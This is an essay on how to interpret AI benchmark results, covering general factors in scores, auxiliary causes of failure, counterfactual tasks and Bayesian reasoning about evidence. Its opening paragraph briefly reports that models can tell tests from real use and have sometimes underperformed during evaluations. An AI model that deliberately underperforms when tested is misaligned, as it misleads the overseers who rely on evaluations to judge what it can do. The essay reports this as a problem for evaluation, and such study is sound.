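Models can also behave differently because they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have underperformed during evaluations. This undermines the assumption, needed to infer ability from test scores, that models behave similarly outside the test.

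Benchmark scores usually overstate how well a model will do in practice, because test problems are more clearly defined than real tasks. But many older benchmarks can understate it, because they forbid tools the model would have in practice, such as a code interpreter or a search engine. Krakauer compares this to assessing literate people without letting them write.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles designed to measure intelligence, with their rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Models that did better on the puzzles were not consistently more popular, nor consistently better at practical tasks such as answering questions or picking out names in a text. The paper presents this comparison in charts, without a measure of correlation, and popularity is a poor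 measure of intelligence. ARC-AGI may therefore still measure intelligence, but people choosing a model for everyday work should not rely on it.

### One factor behind many scores

A claim about an ability would have better support if scores on many benchmarks showed the pattern of correlations described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025). Two benchmarks of mathematical ability, for example, should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with a benchmark of history trivia (discriminant validity). If all benchmarks correlate equally with one another, the scores may reflect something general, but they are not evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

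Several teams have looked for such patterns by treating models like people taking a battery of tests. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, began with 3,862 models on a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They tried to group the scores by the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but, as Kearns recounts, they could not get an acceptable fit. They instead found a narrow factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge, and a general factor, which they preferred to call achievement, that accounted for about 66% of the variance. The scores resembled what psychologists call crystallised intelligence, meaning acquired knowledge and skills, and gave little evidence of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

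In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and also found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. They took this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing under different names.

Krakauer assembled scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, with many scores missing. Among the 19 models with complete scores on a core set of five benchmarks, the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance. That is well above the share that g usually accounts for in people, so at face value AI models have the stronger general factor.

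Such a strong factor leaves little room for discriminant validity. Krakauer subtracted the first component to see what else the five benchmarks had in common. GSM8K then paired with HumanEval, a programming benchmark, at a correlation of 0.53, while MATH, a set of competition problems, paired with graduate-level science questions at 0.59. The two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, ended up in different groups, which would be unexpected if both measured a single mathematical ability.

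Most of the other remaining correlations were negative, and Krakauer interprets them as trade-offs, in which improving one skill weakens another. But arithmetic alone could produce the negative average. When five tests have nearly equal weight in the component, subtracting it forces each model's five remainders to add up to about zero. The average correlation between the tests' remainders must then be close to −1/4, and Krakauer's average is −0.24.

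Factor analysis does not always yield a single factor. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, with names such as long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. Their tasks were more varied, and included summarising, dialogue and judgements about ethics. Their method also affected the result. They kept every factor that passed a common rule of thumb, which Krakauer notes tends to keep too many in small samples. Analysts can also rotate the factors, like the axes of a map, without changing how well they fit the scores. A rotation that ties each factor to a few tests makes the factors easier to name, but it can also break up a general factor. Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the only correct number.

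### How scale can produce a general factor

Thomson's point that a general factor can appear without a general ability also applies to AI models. The factor is even harder to interpret in their case because models differ enormously in size, amount of training text and date of development, and larger, newer models trained on more text are better at almost every skill.

Twelve hypothetical models have two skills, arithmetic and translation, which have nothing in common except that both improve with size. A model's score on each skill is 20, 40 or 60, depending on its size, with 10 points either added or subtracted. Whether a model gains or loses the 10 points in arithmetic has no bearing on whether it gains or loses them in translation.

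| Size | Scores of the four models (arithmetic, translation) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | (10, 10), (10, 30), (30, 10), (30, 30) | 0 |
| Medium | (30, 30), (30, 50), (50, 30), (50, 50) | 0 |
| Large | (50, 50), (50, 70), (70, 50), (70, 70) | 0 |
| All twelve models | | 0.73 |

Among models of the same size, arithmetic scores do not predict translation scores. Across all twelve models, the correlation between the two is 267/367, or 0.73, because size contributes 267 to the variance of each score, the plus-or-minus term contributes 100, and the two skills share only the part due to size. With five such skills, the first component would account for (1 + 4 × 0.73)/5, or 78% of the variance, slightly more than Haznitrama and colleagues found in real models.

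Real scores do follow such trends. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each of the five core benchmarks. After Krakauer removed a straight-line trend over time, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Part of the factor was therefore general progress, but most of it remained, and that remainder may still have causes other than a general ability. Developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, so a company that collects more of it, or cleans it better, may improve its model on every benchmark. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at, and can work on all of them.

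Kearns tried to separate ability from model size, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns then allowed the number of parameters to influence the abilities, and converted the scores to a scale that accounts for lucky guesses and the ceiling at 100%. This analysis produced three main factors instead of one dominant factor, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was a proxy for size.

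The thesis's figures suggest another explanation, which is that converting the scores split the general factor almost by itself. With the converted scores but no information about size, the three main factors came out at 41%, 37% and 14%. The conversion replaces a score s with the logarithm of (s − c)/(1 − s), where c is the score a model would get by guessing. On a yes-or-no task, where c is 0.5, a rise from 75% to 85% counts as 0.85 on the new scale and a rise from 85% to 95% counts as 1.35. The number of abilities an analyst finds can therefore depend on whether the analyst treats those two gains as equal.

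In the same thesis, Kearns used a simpler check to test the effect of size more directly. He removed the influence of size from each task's scores and recalculated the correlations, and the average fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the tendency for scores to rise together, but much of it remains. Parameter count is also a crude measure of scale. Two models with the same number of parameters may have trained on very different amounts of text, and this difference may explain some of the remaining correlation.

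Even if a general factor followed scale perfectly, larger models might do better at everything either because scale gives them one general ability or because it improves many separate skills at once. In both cases, scores would rise together, and controlling for scale would remove the correlation. The twelve imaginary models fit both explanations, so Kearns's distinction between scale and ability helps predict scores but can't settle whether a general ability exists. Answering that question would take evidence about what happens inside the models or how they handle tasks unlike those in the tests.

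### Whether the general factor is shrinking

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell. He compares four periods using the benchmarks GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge). The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a chain of thought.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
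| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The proposed explanation is that developers all began by making models larger and later started to specialise. This is plausible, but the samples are very small, and Krakauer acknowledges that the last is too small for a statistical test. Four models can differ from their average in only three independent ways, so one component must account for much of the variance. Even if the four benchmarks were completely unrelated, the first component would account for about 60% on average. The observed 64% is therefore compatible with a weakened general factor, no general factor, or a strong one that four unusual models happened to hide.

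Krakauer puts more weight on comparing the two middle periods, where the first component's share falls from 92% to 77% when a fifth benchmark is added. Each figure comes from seven models. Release dates within a period are close together, so general progress over time can't explain much of the difference, but a narrower spread of ability could. Removing the four small models from the imaginary dozen lowers the correlation from 0.73 to 0.50, although the remaining models are unchanged. Something similar may happen when weak models drop out of the comparison, or when the best models approach full marks and have little room to differ. When all 22 models with complete scores on the four benchmarks are pooled, the first component still accounts for 93%.

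These correlations are not enough to conclude either that AI is becoming more general or that it is splitting into specialized abilities. As with g in people, a larger general factor would not mean greater ability.

### What a score supports without a theory

A score can support a reliability claim without a theory of intelligence. If the questions are a fair sample from a defined class, and the harness and other conditions match those of later use, then a model that answers 80% of the sample correctly should answer about 80% of the rest correctly. Pollsters reason the same way from a sample of voters to the electorate, without needing a theory of why people vote as they do.

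Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluators should look for this kind of knowledge instead of intelligence. They define a model's generality as its average performance over a range of tasks, weighted by how often each task comes up. They say evaluators should also report success at each level of difficulty, because the average doesn't show which tasks a model is likely to fail. Suppose two models each solve half the tasks, but one solves all the easy ones and none of the hard ones, while the other solves half of each. A user can anticipate only the first model's failures.

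This is sensible advice, and it lets evaluators avoid defining intelligence. They still have to choose the range of tasks, decide how much each one counts and say which are hard. Dhar and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee that testing on more tasks gives tighter bounds on future performance on new tasks drawn from the same range. The guarantee doesn't cover a company that wants to use a model for something outside that range.

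Factor scores can support somewhat broader claims about reliability because they help predict how models will do on tasks not used to calculate those scores. Kearns estimated each model's abilities from 18 of the 19 tasks, used the lower-scoring 80% of models to learn how those abilities related to the remaining task, and then predicted how the top 20% would do on it. Repeating this for every task gave an average squared error of 1.16 on the converted scale, compared with 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. A method based on principal components had an error of 1.47, which was not statistically significantly different from 1.16. All 19 tasks came from one collection and used multiple-choice questions, so the result supports predictions about similar tests but provides little evidence about open-ended work.

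A high score alone doesn't establish a general capacity, because memorised answers or the shortcuts that multiple-choice questions allow could also produce it. Finding a general factor in the scores doesn't settle which explanation is right, since such a factor, like g, describes only how test-takers differ. The pattern of a model's mistakes can help show what its score measures. If most of its failures on GSM8K were failures of reasoning, the score would at least track reasoning, but it would mainly reflect something else if most came from misread questions or answers in the wrong format.

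### Low scores

The same problems affect low scores and any claim that a model lacks an ability. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a text version of Raven's matrices, a test in which the taker works out the rule behind a grid of patterns and supplies the missing pattern. Each model answered the same 200 items twice, once by choosing from eight options and once by writing the answer.

| | Choosing from eight options | Writing the answer |
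|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| People (nine in each format) | 43.0% | 44.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 in one format and 22 points lower in the other. It beat the human average on multiple-choice questions but fell below it on written answers, so people who saw only one set of results might have reached opposite conclusions about whether its abstract reasoning was below human level. Both formats used the same items and underlying rules, so the answer format was an auxiliary factor large enough to reverse the conclusion.

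A limit on output can also lower a model's score. When Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast reasoned at length on one test, they used up their output allowance and did worse, so the researchers switched their reasoning off. The format of the task can matter too. In another test, models had to find tokens hidden in boxes without searching the same box needlessly. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes as an image, and 0.99 when the researchers added text that contained no new information. Scores can also vary by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy image version over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so one unlucky run could have made it look incapable of the task.

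A low score is still useful evidence that a model is unreliable under the tested conditions, which may be all a buyer needs to know. To claim that the model can't do the task at all, a researcher has to rule out the format, the harness, the prompt and bad luck as causes of the low score, just as someone claiming that a model has an ability has to rule out memorisation and shortcuts. Bengio and colleagues note that performance depends so much on the examples and the prompt that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something.

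In February 2026, their own report listed mathematics and science problems that require "novel insight" among those that most experts agreed AI could not solve. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Anyone who regards that proof as a recombination of known techniques can still defend the claim, but the dispute is then about what counts as novel insight. No benchmark can settle that dispute until its makers have defined novel insight and found a task that requires it.

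## What success and failure show when the task is changed

A model can get a high score because it has memorised the answers, or a low one because of the answer format. Researchers try to rule out such explanations by changing the task in a way that should not matter to a system with the ability being tested, then checking whether performance holds. For example, someone who can multiply can work out the price of 17 loaves as easily as 14, unlike someone who has memorised only the answer for 14. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) applied this method to language models using "counterfactual tasks", which change one usual condition of a familiar kind of problem. In one, GPT-4 had to draw objects upside down.

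Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this the robustness strategy and set out the inference in three steps.

1. If a model has a capability, it should perform robustly on any type of task for which that capability suffices.
2. The model fails on some task of that type.
3. So we should lower our confidence that it has the capability, because the capability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

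They compare the model to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor would start to suspect that the student had cheated or memorised old questions.

The first step depends heavily on the word "suffices", because hardly any task requires only one ability. Language models have often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters. Grzankowski and colleagues liken the failure to a limit on perception. Being able to count does not suffice for this task if the test-taker can't perceive the letters.

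People also fail on altered questions. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer two, although the Ark was Noah's. Language models make a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says that the injured boy is "my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, but models have given that answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died in the crash. People who make the Moses mistake can still understand what they read, so failing the altered riddle is, by itself, weak evidence that models can't.

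The experimenter also has to decide how much of the task to change. If only the names in a story are different, a model that has memorised the original may still pass. A bigger change makes memorised answers less useful, but may add demands the original task didn't have.

### Why an able model might fail

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes three auxiliary factors that can make a language model fail at something it is able to do.

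A model can fail a task because the task demands something beyond the ability being tested. To find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar, a researcher can ask it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. Models often do better when the researcher compares probabilities. Answering the question requires an explicit judgement about sentences, which is a separate skill from keeping track of grammar.

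Another factor is that a standard language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may fail when it has to answer at once and succeed when it can write out its working first. Researchers have built an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before producing a word. They gave it a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

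A network can also fail at a task it has a method for because other mechanisms inside it interfere. Researchers trained small networks to add numbers as on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. They looked inside one and found that it had already formed a general method for such sums while it was still getting new ones wrong. Answers it had memorised earlier in training were interfering with the method, and the network did better on new sums once further training had removed the memorised answers.

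A factor is auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability under test. Researchers can measure whether it lowers performance, but whether it is separate depends on what they mean by the ability, and they often disagree about that.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 and 57 university students many problems of this kind. Some were as simple as this one, and others added complications, such as a reversed sequence. GPT-3 did better than the students overall, mainly because of the simplest problems. GPT-3 and the students also tended to do worse on the same kinds of problem, with a correlation of 0.70. GPT-3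 again beat the student average on a second test, the digit matrices, which involved filling in the last cell of a three-by-three grid of numbers. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve new problems by analogy, although nobody had trained it to do so.

Damian Hodel and Jevin West disagreed in *Response* (2023), arguing that the tests could not establish such an ability, and they tried the letter problems with a shuffled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) made a more systematic study in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new positions, making seven alphabets of each kind, and also made alphabets out of symbols. The solver could see the new alphabet while working. For example, suppose the alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n and ends p d i c s e. If b f z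 t changes to b f z n, then p d i c should change to p d i s, because s comes after c in this alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell also moved the blank in the digit matrices from the last cell to a random one.

| | Simplest letter problems, all alphabets | Digit matrices, blank in the last cell | Digit matrices, blank in a random cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4% | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | not tested | not tested |
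| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 81.3% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 81.0% | 47.7% |

On the simplest letter problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply as the alphabets became less familiar. On harder letter problems, people and models both did badly even with the normal alphabet, so those problems were a poor test of the effect of changing it. Replacing the digits in the matrices with symbols made almost no difference to people's or models' performance. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models often lack robust, general reasoning, though they may have some capacity for abstract reasoning.

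Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet added an auxiliary demand. They argued that a solver must count along a list to find each letter's position, and language models were known to count badly. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, which it mostly used to look up letter positions. By their error counts, it solved 40 of 60 problems in which the relevant letters were next to each other in the new alphabet, and 30 of 60 in which they were two places apart. It did about as well as people, while ordinary GPT-4 did significantly worse. The code-running version got nine problems wrong in one group of ten, and it had not used code to measure the gap between letters in any of those nine.

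Lewis and Mitchell deny that the problems require counting, because a solver only has to understand what "next" means and find the next letter in the list. They had tested this ability by asking the models for the letter before or after a given one. When the letters had been reordered, GPT-4 gave the next letter correctly every time and the previous one 97% of the time. Difficulty with counting is therefore a poor explanation of its failures on problems that only required the next letter, though a better one for problems that required moving two letters along. It does not apply to the digit matrices with a moved blank, where GPT-4 could also identify the empty cell in all nine cases.

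The test with code had another weakness. Webb and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4 to give only the answer, but let the version with code write out its reasoning at length. This removed a limit on computation as well as the need to count, so either change could explain the improvement.

Newer models can solve these problems, but some do much better than others. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested five models on 1,200 problems from Webb and colleagues' shuffled-alphabet benchmark. GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, solved 99.2% of the problems with adjacent letters and 97.3% of those with letters two places apart. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, solved 58.7% and 29.5%. In an earlier study, people solved 51.5% of the two-apart problems.

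So no general barrier stops language models from solving analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet. It is less certain that GPT-5.4 would do as well with a different alphabet, because Long and colleagues used only one and the problems had been public for more than two years. Memorization probably doesn't fully explain its success, since its score on the adjacent-letter problems rose from 89.3% at the lowest reasoning setting to 99.2% at the highest, and reasoning for longer should not help much with recall. GPT-5.4's success doesn't show that the original claim about GPT-3 was right, because GPT-3 is a different model.

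GLM-5.3's low score also needs careful interpretation. In one kind of problem, the solver must correct a sequence with a wrong letter in it, and GLM-5.3 solved only 7% of these when the letters were two places apart. Long and colleagues accepted only one answer to each problem, but some problems have more than one defensible answer. For example, in the shuffled alphabet above, x k l y w changes to x y l k w. The rule could be to sort the letters or to swap the second and fourth. For h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j. Webb and colleagues found that 23 of the 50 errors GPT-4 made with code followed a valid alternative rule.

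A benchmark's official answers can also differ from the ones people give. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks of social and common-sense judgement. The participants' answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time on average. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, they matched 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. A model that fails such a test may be giving the same answers as most people.

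### Nested sentences and the training that people received

A dispute about grammar shows what can go wrong when researchers test people and models under different conditions. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", one clause sits inside another, and "holds" goes with "man" while "are" goes with "keys". Many linguists regard the ability to process such structures as a hallmark of human language.

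*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on sentences with nested clauses. Each version received the beginning of a sentence and was tested on whether it assigned a higher probability to the correct form of the next verb. The models made almost no errors when the inner clause was short, as in "The keys that the man holds". The test then added three words to the clause, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". In the hardest pattern, where the man was singular and both the keys and the cabinets were plural, the models chose the wrong verb more often than the right one, probably because the plural nouns misled them. People had done better than chance in an earlier experiment. The published version, *Can Transformers Process Recursive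 Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, extended the test to eight models.

Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, pointed out that the people had received instructions, 40 training trials and feedback after every answer, while the models had received only the beginning of each sentence. Language models learn from all kinds of internet text, including careless comments and deliberate jokes, so they had no indication that these sentences should be grammatical.

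Lampinen tested Chinchilla, a newer and much larger model with 70 billion parameters. Without example sentences, it too did worse than chance on two of the hard patterns. Lampinen then placed two correct sentences before each question, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy." These were simpler than the test sentences and used different vocabulary. With them, Chinchilla made fewer errors than people on every pattern. With eight example sentences, its error rate fell below 10% on every pattern, and a model a tenth of its size also did better than people. A search of the training data found none of the test sentences.

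The examples could hardly have taught Chinchilla the grammar, since even eight sentences with no nested clauses were enough for it to beat the human results on the hardest pattern. Most likely, the examples showed what sort of text should follow. When Lampinen looked again at the human data, people did not seem to do better than chance the first time they saw the hardest pattern after training. That evidence is thin, because only 55 people finished the experiment and each saw the pattern five times.

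The comparison still isn't exact, because the people read Italian and looked for errors, while the models completed English sentences. Lampinen also didn't test GPT-2, which might have benefited less from examples because larger models generally respond better to them. Lakretz and colleagues may therefore have been right about the models they tested. Lampinen refuted the broader claim that models of this design can't process such sentences as reliably as people can. However, Lampinen cites a study of another reasoning task in which examples helped some models but still left them less robust than people.

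### The Tower of Hanoi and the river crossing

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, made a broader claim about reasoning models. It used puzzles that can be made harder step by step without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player must first move the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then move the largest, then put the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks need at least 2^n − 1 moves.

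Shojaee and colleagues tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Models that wrote out long reasoning did no better on easy puzzles than versions that didn't. They did better on medium puzzles, but on hard ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them a method for solving the puzzle did not help. The team concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

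Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the models had to list every move and could reach their token limit. That limit was 64,000 tokens for most of them, and Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten. The last column below shows how often a player who knows the method but gets one move in every 100 wrong would finish without an error.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no slips |
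|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically zero |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

A list for 15 disks could not fit within the limit, so a failure there shows nothing about reasoning. But most models collapsed before nine disks, where the list would have used less than a tenth of the limit. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models stopped early by choice. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some failures, but not those in which a model listed its moves and made an illegal one.

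Slips are another possible cause. A steady error rate of 1% per move would produce a collapse at about the puzzle size where it was observed, even if the player knew the method perfectly. Providing an explicit method did not help, which fits this explanation because it suggests that the difficulty lay in carrying out the moves rather than working them out. That would count as a failure of reasoning only if reasoning includes following a procedure hundreds of times without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues list exact computation among the limitations they found, and this limitation matters to users who need exact computation however the failure is classified.

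The river-crossing puzzle had a worse flaw. Actors, each with their own agent, must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues included these unsolvable versions, and their scoring program gave zero to every answer to them, even a correct statement that the puzzle was impossible. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examined both puzzles, also criticises the use of unsolvable starting positions. Results from the unsolvable versions should not count towards any conclusion about the models.

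Lawsen also asked several models, including the newer Claude Opus 4 and o3, to write a program that would solve the 15-disk tower. They did so with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen could afford only a few trials. Asking for a program avoided the output limit, but the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so a model could reproduce a program from its training data without being able to plan. A better test would use a new puzzle that an equally short program could solve. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so even a sound result about them would not establish a limit on the models of 2026.

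### One model with two scores

In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. A harness typically sends the model a series of requests during a game. If these don't include the model's earlier reasoning, the model has to work out again what it had concluded about the rules.

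Each figure describes a system made up of the model and a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent this way. If a company plans to use Astra with software that discards its reasoning, the lower figure is the better guide to how Astra will perform. The lower figure is also the right one for comparing Astra with other models that ran in the standard harness, since some of them might improve just as much with the other harness.

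The higher figure is more informative about what the model can do, because the second harness gave the model back its own reasoning, which contained nothing about the games that it hadn't worked out itself. A higher score from a harness that supplied the rules would not support the same conclusion. Human players also remember what they have learned from one move to the next, so a comparison with people is fairer when the model can too. Treating 62.7% as the limit of Astra's ability would have attributed to the model a shortfall that came almost entirely from the harness.

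The higher figure supports the claim that Astra is reliable at games of this kind when it runs in software that keeps its reasoning, but it still doesn't establish a general ability to learn unfamiliar things. If the task ran for weeks, or produced more notes than the model could take in at once, the software would have to select what to keep, and the result might be different.

### How much a result should change our confidence

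Bayes' rule shows how much these auxiliary factors matter. Suppose a model is equally likely to have or lack some ability. Suppose also that a model with the ability would fail the test 40% of the time for other reasons, such as a confusing format or too little room for the answer, while a model without it would fail 95% of the time. Out of 100 models of each kind, 40 with the ability and 95 without it would fail. So if all we know about a model is that it failed, the probability that it has the ability is 40/135, or about 30%.

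Now suppose the experimenters fix the format and allow enough room, so that a model with the ability fails only 5% of the time. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is then 5%. How much a success shows also depends on the test. A model with the ability might succeed 90% of the time. A model without it might succeed half the time if the questions have leaked into its training data, but only 5% of the time on fresh questions.

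| Result | How often with the ability | How often without it | Probability of the ability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, with many other possible causes | 40% | 95% | 30% |
| Failure, with most other causes removed | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Success on leaked questions | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| Success on fresh questions | 90% | 5% | 95% |

The figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the precise values for real models. But they show how a failure can be evidence without being strong evidence, and why better experiments are worth doing. The same failure can leave a probability of 30% or 5%, depending on what the experimenters have ruled out.

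The robustness strategy combines a success with a failure. If a model succeeds on leaked questions and then fails on a changed version that has many other possible causes of failure, the probability that it has the ability drops slightly, to about 43%. If the experimenters have removed most of those other causes, the probability falls to about 9%. This assumes that the two results are independent once we know whether the model has the ability.

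Repeating a test may add less evidence than it seems to. Two independent failures of the first kind would lower the probability to about 15%. But if the harness cuts off every long answer, the second failure has the same cause as the first and adds almost no information. Shojaee and colleagues made 25 attempts at each size, which measured reliability in their conditions well but could not reveal a fault that affected all 25.

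### When an excuse for failure is legitimate

Sceptics can reasonably reply that appeals to auxiliary factors can excuse any failure. If a model fails, its defenders can blame the prompt. If it fails again with a new prompt, they can blame the token limit, and then the harness. Lampinen notes that critics of the distinction between competence and performance in linguistics have long complained, similarly, that claims about competence are essentially unfalsifiable.

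In terms of Bayes' rule, such a defender raises the estimated rate at which an able model would fail. If that estimate rises from 40% to 95%, the same rate as for models without the ability, a failure leaves the odds unchanged. But a success is then no evidence either, because both kinds of model would succeed 5% of the time. A defender can't consistently dismiss failures because the test is flawed and still count successes, unless there is some reason to think the flaw affects only the failures.

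Attributing a failure to an auxiliary factor requires evidence other than the failure itself. The simplest way to get it is to test the factor separately. If a model can't count items in a plain list, poor counting is a plausible reason for its failure on a harder task that requires counting. Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-4 this way with questions about neighbouring letters, and it passed.

Stronger evidence comes from removing only that factor and seeing whether performance recovers. Lampinen came close to this by adding a few easy sentences without changing the test questions. The help must not supply the missing ability, so a system known to lack that ability should still fail when given the same help. A program recalled from a textbook would not pass this check, because a system without the ability could use it to succeed.

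A real auxiliary factor should also predict which tasks a model will fail. If a limit of 64,000 tokens were the cause, models should fail the Tower of Hanoi from 13 disks upwards, so the limit can't explain why they failed at eight or nine. If models slip at a steady rate, their success rate should decline gradually as the number of moves grows, and researchers could check this against where the first error occurs in each list. Defenders of the model would be more convincing if they made such predictions before seeing the results, and named a result that would persuade them the ability was missing.

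Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct evidence comes from looking inside the model. Researchers did this with the networks that learned clock arithmetic, and could identify both the general method and the memorised answers that interfered with it. This is much harder in large models. Finding a mechanism that looks right also isn't enough, because a network can contain a mechanism that contributes little to its answers. Researchers would have to show that disabling the mechanism makes the model fail tasks it used to pass, and that removing the interference makes it pass tasks it used to fail.

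## What can be inferred from how language models are built

Researchers have traced only a few of a large model's answers back to the mechanisms that produced them. Many critics of AI argue instead from widely available facts about language models: engineers design them, training rewards them for predicting the next token, most of what they learn comes from text, and they have no bodies. Critics have inferred from each of these facts that the models are not intelligent, however well they do on tests.

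### The argument that only the human mind is a black box

Vannacci (2026) makes this argument clearly in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature replying to a Comment that inferred human-level intelligence from what LLMs can do.

1. We attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of their behaviour. The concept comes from the human case, and nobody fully understands the mechanisms that produce human thought.
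2. People design and build LLMs, so we know how they operate, which is by statistical optimisation of next-token prediction.
3. That known mechanism is enough to explain what LLMs do.
4. So an LLM's behaviour gives us no reason to call it intelligent, unless the mechanism cannot fully account for that behaviour.

The letter does not say that machine intelligence is impossible. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer statement in Italian, Vannacci also grants that engineers often can't retrace the steps behind a particular output. But on this view, a complex system need not be mysterious if we know its architecture and what its training optimised.

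Neuroscientists would mostly accept what the argument says about people. The difficulties begin with the claim that we know how LLMs work.

### The training rule and the procedure it produces

Developers know the rule they used to train a model and can read the value of every parameter. But training produced the procedure the network uses to answer a question, and the developers did not write it. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, models learn their own strategies for solving problems, and these strategies are "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

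The small networks that learned clock arithmetic relied on memorised answers early in training and on a general method later, although the training rule stayed the same. Someone who knew only the rule could not have told which one a network was using. The same is true of large models. GPT-5.4 did far better than GLM-5.3 on the shuffled-alphabet problems, but both began as next-token predictors, so that fact can't explain the difference.

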